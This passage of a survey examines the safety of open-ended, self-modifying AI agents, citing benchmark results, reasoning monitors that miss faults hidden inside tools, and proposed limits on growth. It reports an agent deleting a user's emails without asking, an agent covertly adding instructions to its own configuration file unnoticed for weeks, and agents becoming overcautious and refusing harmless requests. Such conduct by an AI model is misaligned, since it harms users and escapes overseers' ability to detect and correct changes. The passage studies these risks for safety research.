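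In SEABench, agents that had changed in response to ordinary feedback acted unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, and unchanged agents in none. These figures exaggerate the difference, because a program had searched for tasks on which only the changed agent acted unsafely. Across all the task versions the program tried, changed agents acted unsafely in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and unchanged agents in 833 (24%). Even this gap may be larger than in ordinary use, since the program kept revising tasks to find such cases. In the 720 tests, the changed agents also completed more tasks (47.2% compared with 35.7%). SEABench is good evidence that ordinary feedback can lead to unsafe changes, but it does not estimate how often they occur in practice.

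Failures were most common when agents could change their tools. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Das and colleagues also tested a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. For agents with changed tools, it caught only 54.8% of harmful outputs, because a fault inside a tool may not appear in the reasoning. Evaluators therefore have to test new tools directly.

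### Control and creativity

Restricting what a system can become would make it easier to test, but may also stop it from producing anything worthwhile. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, trace this tension to designers' indirect control over an open-ended search. A designer who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy, but in an open-ended search she rewards something that she hopes will lead to what she wants. The resulting agents may then pursue goals of their own, just as people use birth control even though evolution favoured reproduction.

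Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, including discoveries that could help someone build a weapon. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and what they may share. The free society risks serious harm, while the controlled one may never make the discoveries the technology depends on.

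A restriction can remove stepping stones in the same way. For example, a complete ban on falling would be safer for a real robot, but it would have prevented the clumsy attempts through which POET's walkers learned to jump.

Ecoffet and colleagues call one version of this problem "selective discovery", which means finding good designs without ever trying a catastrophic one. They suggest a benchmark in which a program must find as many new robot behaviours as possible without testing any that makes the robot hit a wall. The program would have to predict crashes, and if its predictions were too cautious, it would also reject harmless behaviours.

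Breeders made foxes tame in 30 generations, which suggests that people can sometimes change what evolution has produced. But the cane toads released in Australia to solve one problem did great ecological damage without solving it. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations. One experiment they propose is to stop a run, copy it, and continue each copy with different random numbers. Testing one copy would be informative about the others if they developed similarly, but each would need its own tests if they diverged.

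### The argument for safety before deployment

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that researchers should deal with the risks of open-ended systems before deploying them widely. They name seven:

- Unpredictability: a system that keeps producing new things becomes harder to forecast.
- Loss of control: guidance that suited an earlier version may not suit a later one.
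- Misalignment: the system's values can drift away from those of people, even if each part behaves well separately.
- Poor traceability: small early differences can have large effects, so it is hard to reproduce a result or find its cause.
- Wasted resources: a long run may produce nothing useful.
- Social harm: new products may arrive faster than institutions can respond, with nobody clearly responsible for them.
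- Trade-offs: designers cannot maximise safety, speed and novelty together.

They conclude that safety has to be assessed continually. In their formal version, an observer estimates the expected harm of a future artifact, and the artifact is acceptable if the estimate is no higher than a threshold ε. Certification fails if one artifact falls within the threshold and a later one exceeds it. As written, both estimates use what the observer knows at the same moment, so the formula covers only dangers she can already foresee. They describe the harder case in words, where a danger becomes apparent only after the system has changed.

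Their evidence comes partly from OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent that they consider a precursor of open-ended systems. In one reported incident, it began deleting a user's emails after an instruction to ask first dropped out of its working memory. In another, it scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw's public registry of skills.

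These incidents show that an agent can change in use without anyone noticing, but they do not establish how often this happens or that open-endedness caused it. The email deletions resulted from forgetting, which can also affect an agent that invents nothing. The claim that unpredictability leads to danger also needs support, since a random walk becomes harder to predict without becoming harmful. The studies by Shao, Zhao and Das and their colleagues provide stronger evidence because they compare agents before and after changes, or compare changed agents with unchanged ones.

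Sheth and colleagues are not entirely consistent about when action is needed. They call for it "before further development" at one point and before large-scale deployment elsewhere, and they also say that they do not want broad limits on development. Requiring action only before large-scale deployment is easier to defend, because researchers need working systems to find out how those systems fail.

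Some critics reply that open-ended methods can make AI safer, for instance by generating varied tests that expose weaknesses. Sheth and colleagues agree, but answer that the same methods can also produce failures outside the range anyone has tested.

### When people can no longer follow

Hughes and colleagues point out that people can guide a system only if they at least partly understand what it produces. Their definition of open-endedness requires that an observer can learn from a system's products, so a system whose products become too complex for people to learn from is no longer open-ended for human observers. Keeping people informed is therefore necessary for open-endedness as well as safety.

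The system may keep changing after it is tested. Hughes and colleagues note that a superhuman system with a better memory than people might still count as open-ended by its own judgement. People would no longer be able to supervise it, but it could still affect them.

Learnability is also a weaker requirement than the understanding a safety reviewer needs. Someone might learn to predict which tool an agent will write next without being able to tell whether that tool leaks data. Hughes and colleagues suggest building systems that explain their outputs and alert people to unexpected ones. Reviewers would still need to check the explanations against what the outputs do.

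### Bounded growth and its costs

Researchers can let a system grow within limits and review the results. Sheth and colleagues propose several limits, including running the system in a sandbox (an isolated environment), having people choose which products it builds on, and capping how complex its products may become. Each limit leaves room for useful growth but has a drawback.

A sandbox prevents a bad version from doing damage outside, but it also removes influences that the system could have used. The evolved radio could not have appeared in a room without radio signals. Behaviour that is safe in a simulation may also fail in the real world. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a partial check that takes few resources: training agents in one simulator and testing them in a more accurate one.

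Limiting the length of a run caps its cost and the number of changes to review, but the run may end before anything useful appears. Sheth and colleagues give the example of FunSearch, which evolves programs and needed about a million iterations to find a useful method for packing items into bins.

Human reviewers can catch things that no automatic test covers, but they are slow. At one minute each, a million candidates would take one reviewer more than eight years of full-time work. Reviewers may also discard a candidate that looks unpromising but would have led to a better one. A complexity budget for each step makes the steps easier to review, but it slows growth, and many small steps can still add up to a large change.

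Lin and colleagues measured the downside of another bound, a stricter rule for accepting updates. Their open rule accepted updates freely, while the strict rule required evidence of improvement and a check for losses on earlier cases.

| Measure | Open rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Better updates rejected | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 69.0% | 47.2% |
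| Accepted updates that helped on new tasks | 9.3% | 29.5% |

The strict rule halved the rate of harmful updates, mainly by accepting fewer updates. It was no better at predicting which updates would work on new tasks. Agents under the strict rule still finished with higher scores on new tasks, especially when conditions had changed. When an agent is updated only a few times, avoiding bad changes may matter more than finding every good one.

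Zhao and colleagues found that including records of refusals in agents' memory reduced unsafe behaviour, but the agents then also refused some harmless requests. Evaluators therefore need to measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

Developers could also keep a frozen, approved version in use while a copy grows in a sandbox, and replace it only after the copy passes review. The test results would then apply to the version people are using. But that version could not learn from its users between releases, and reviewers would have to check many changes at once. If each release contained 30 modifications, each with the 3% risk from the earlier example, about six releases in ten would contain at least one break for reviewers to find and repair.
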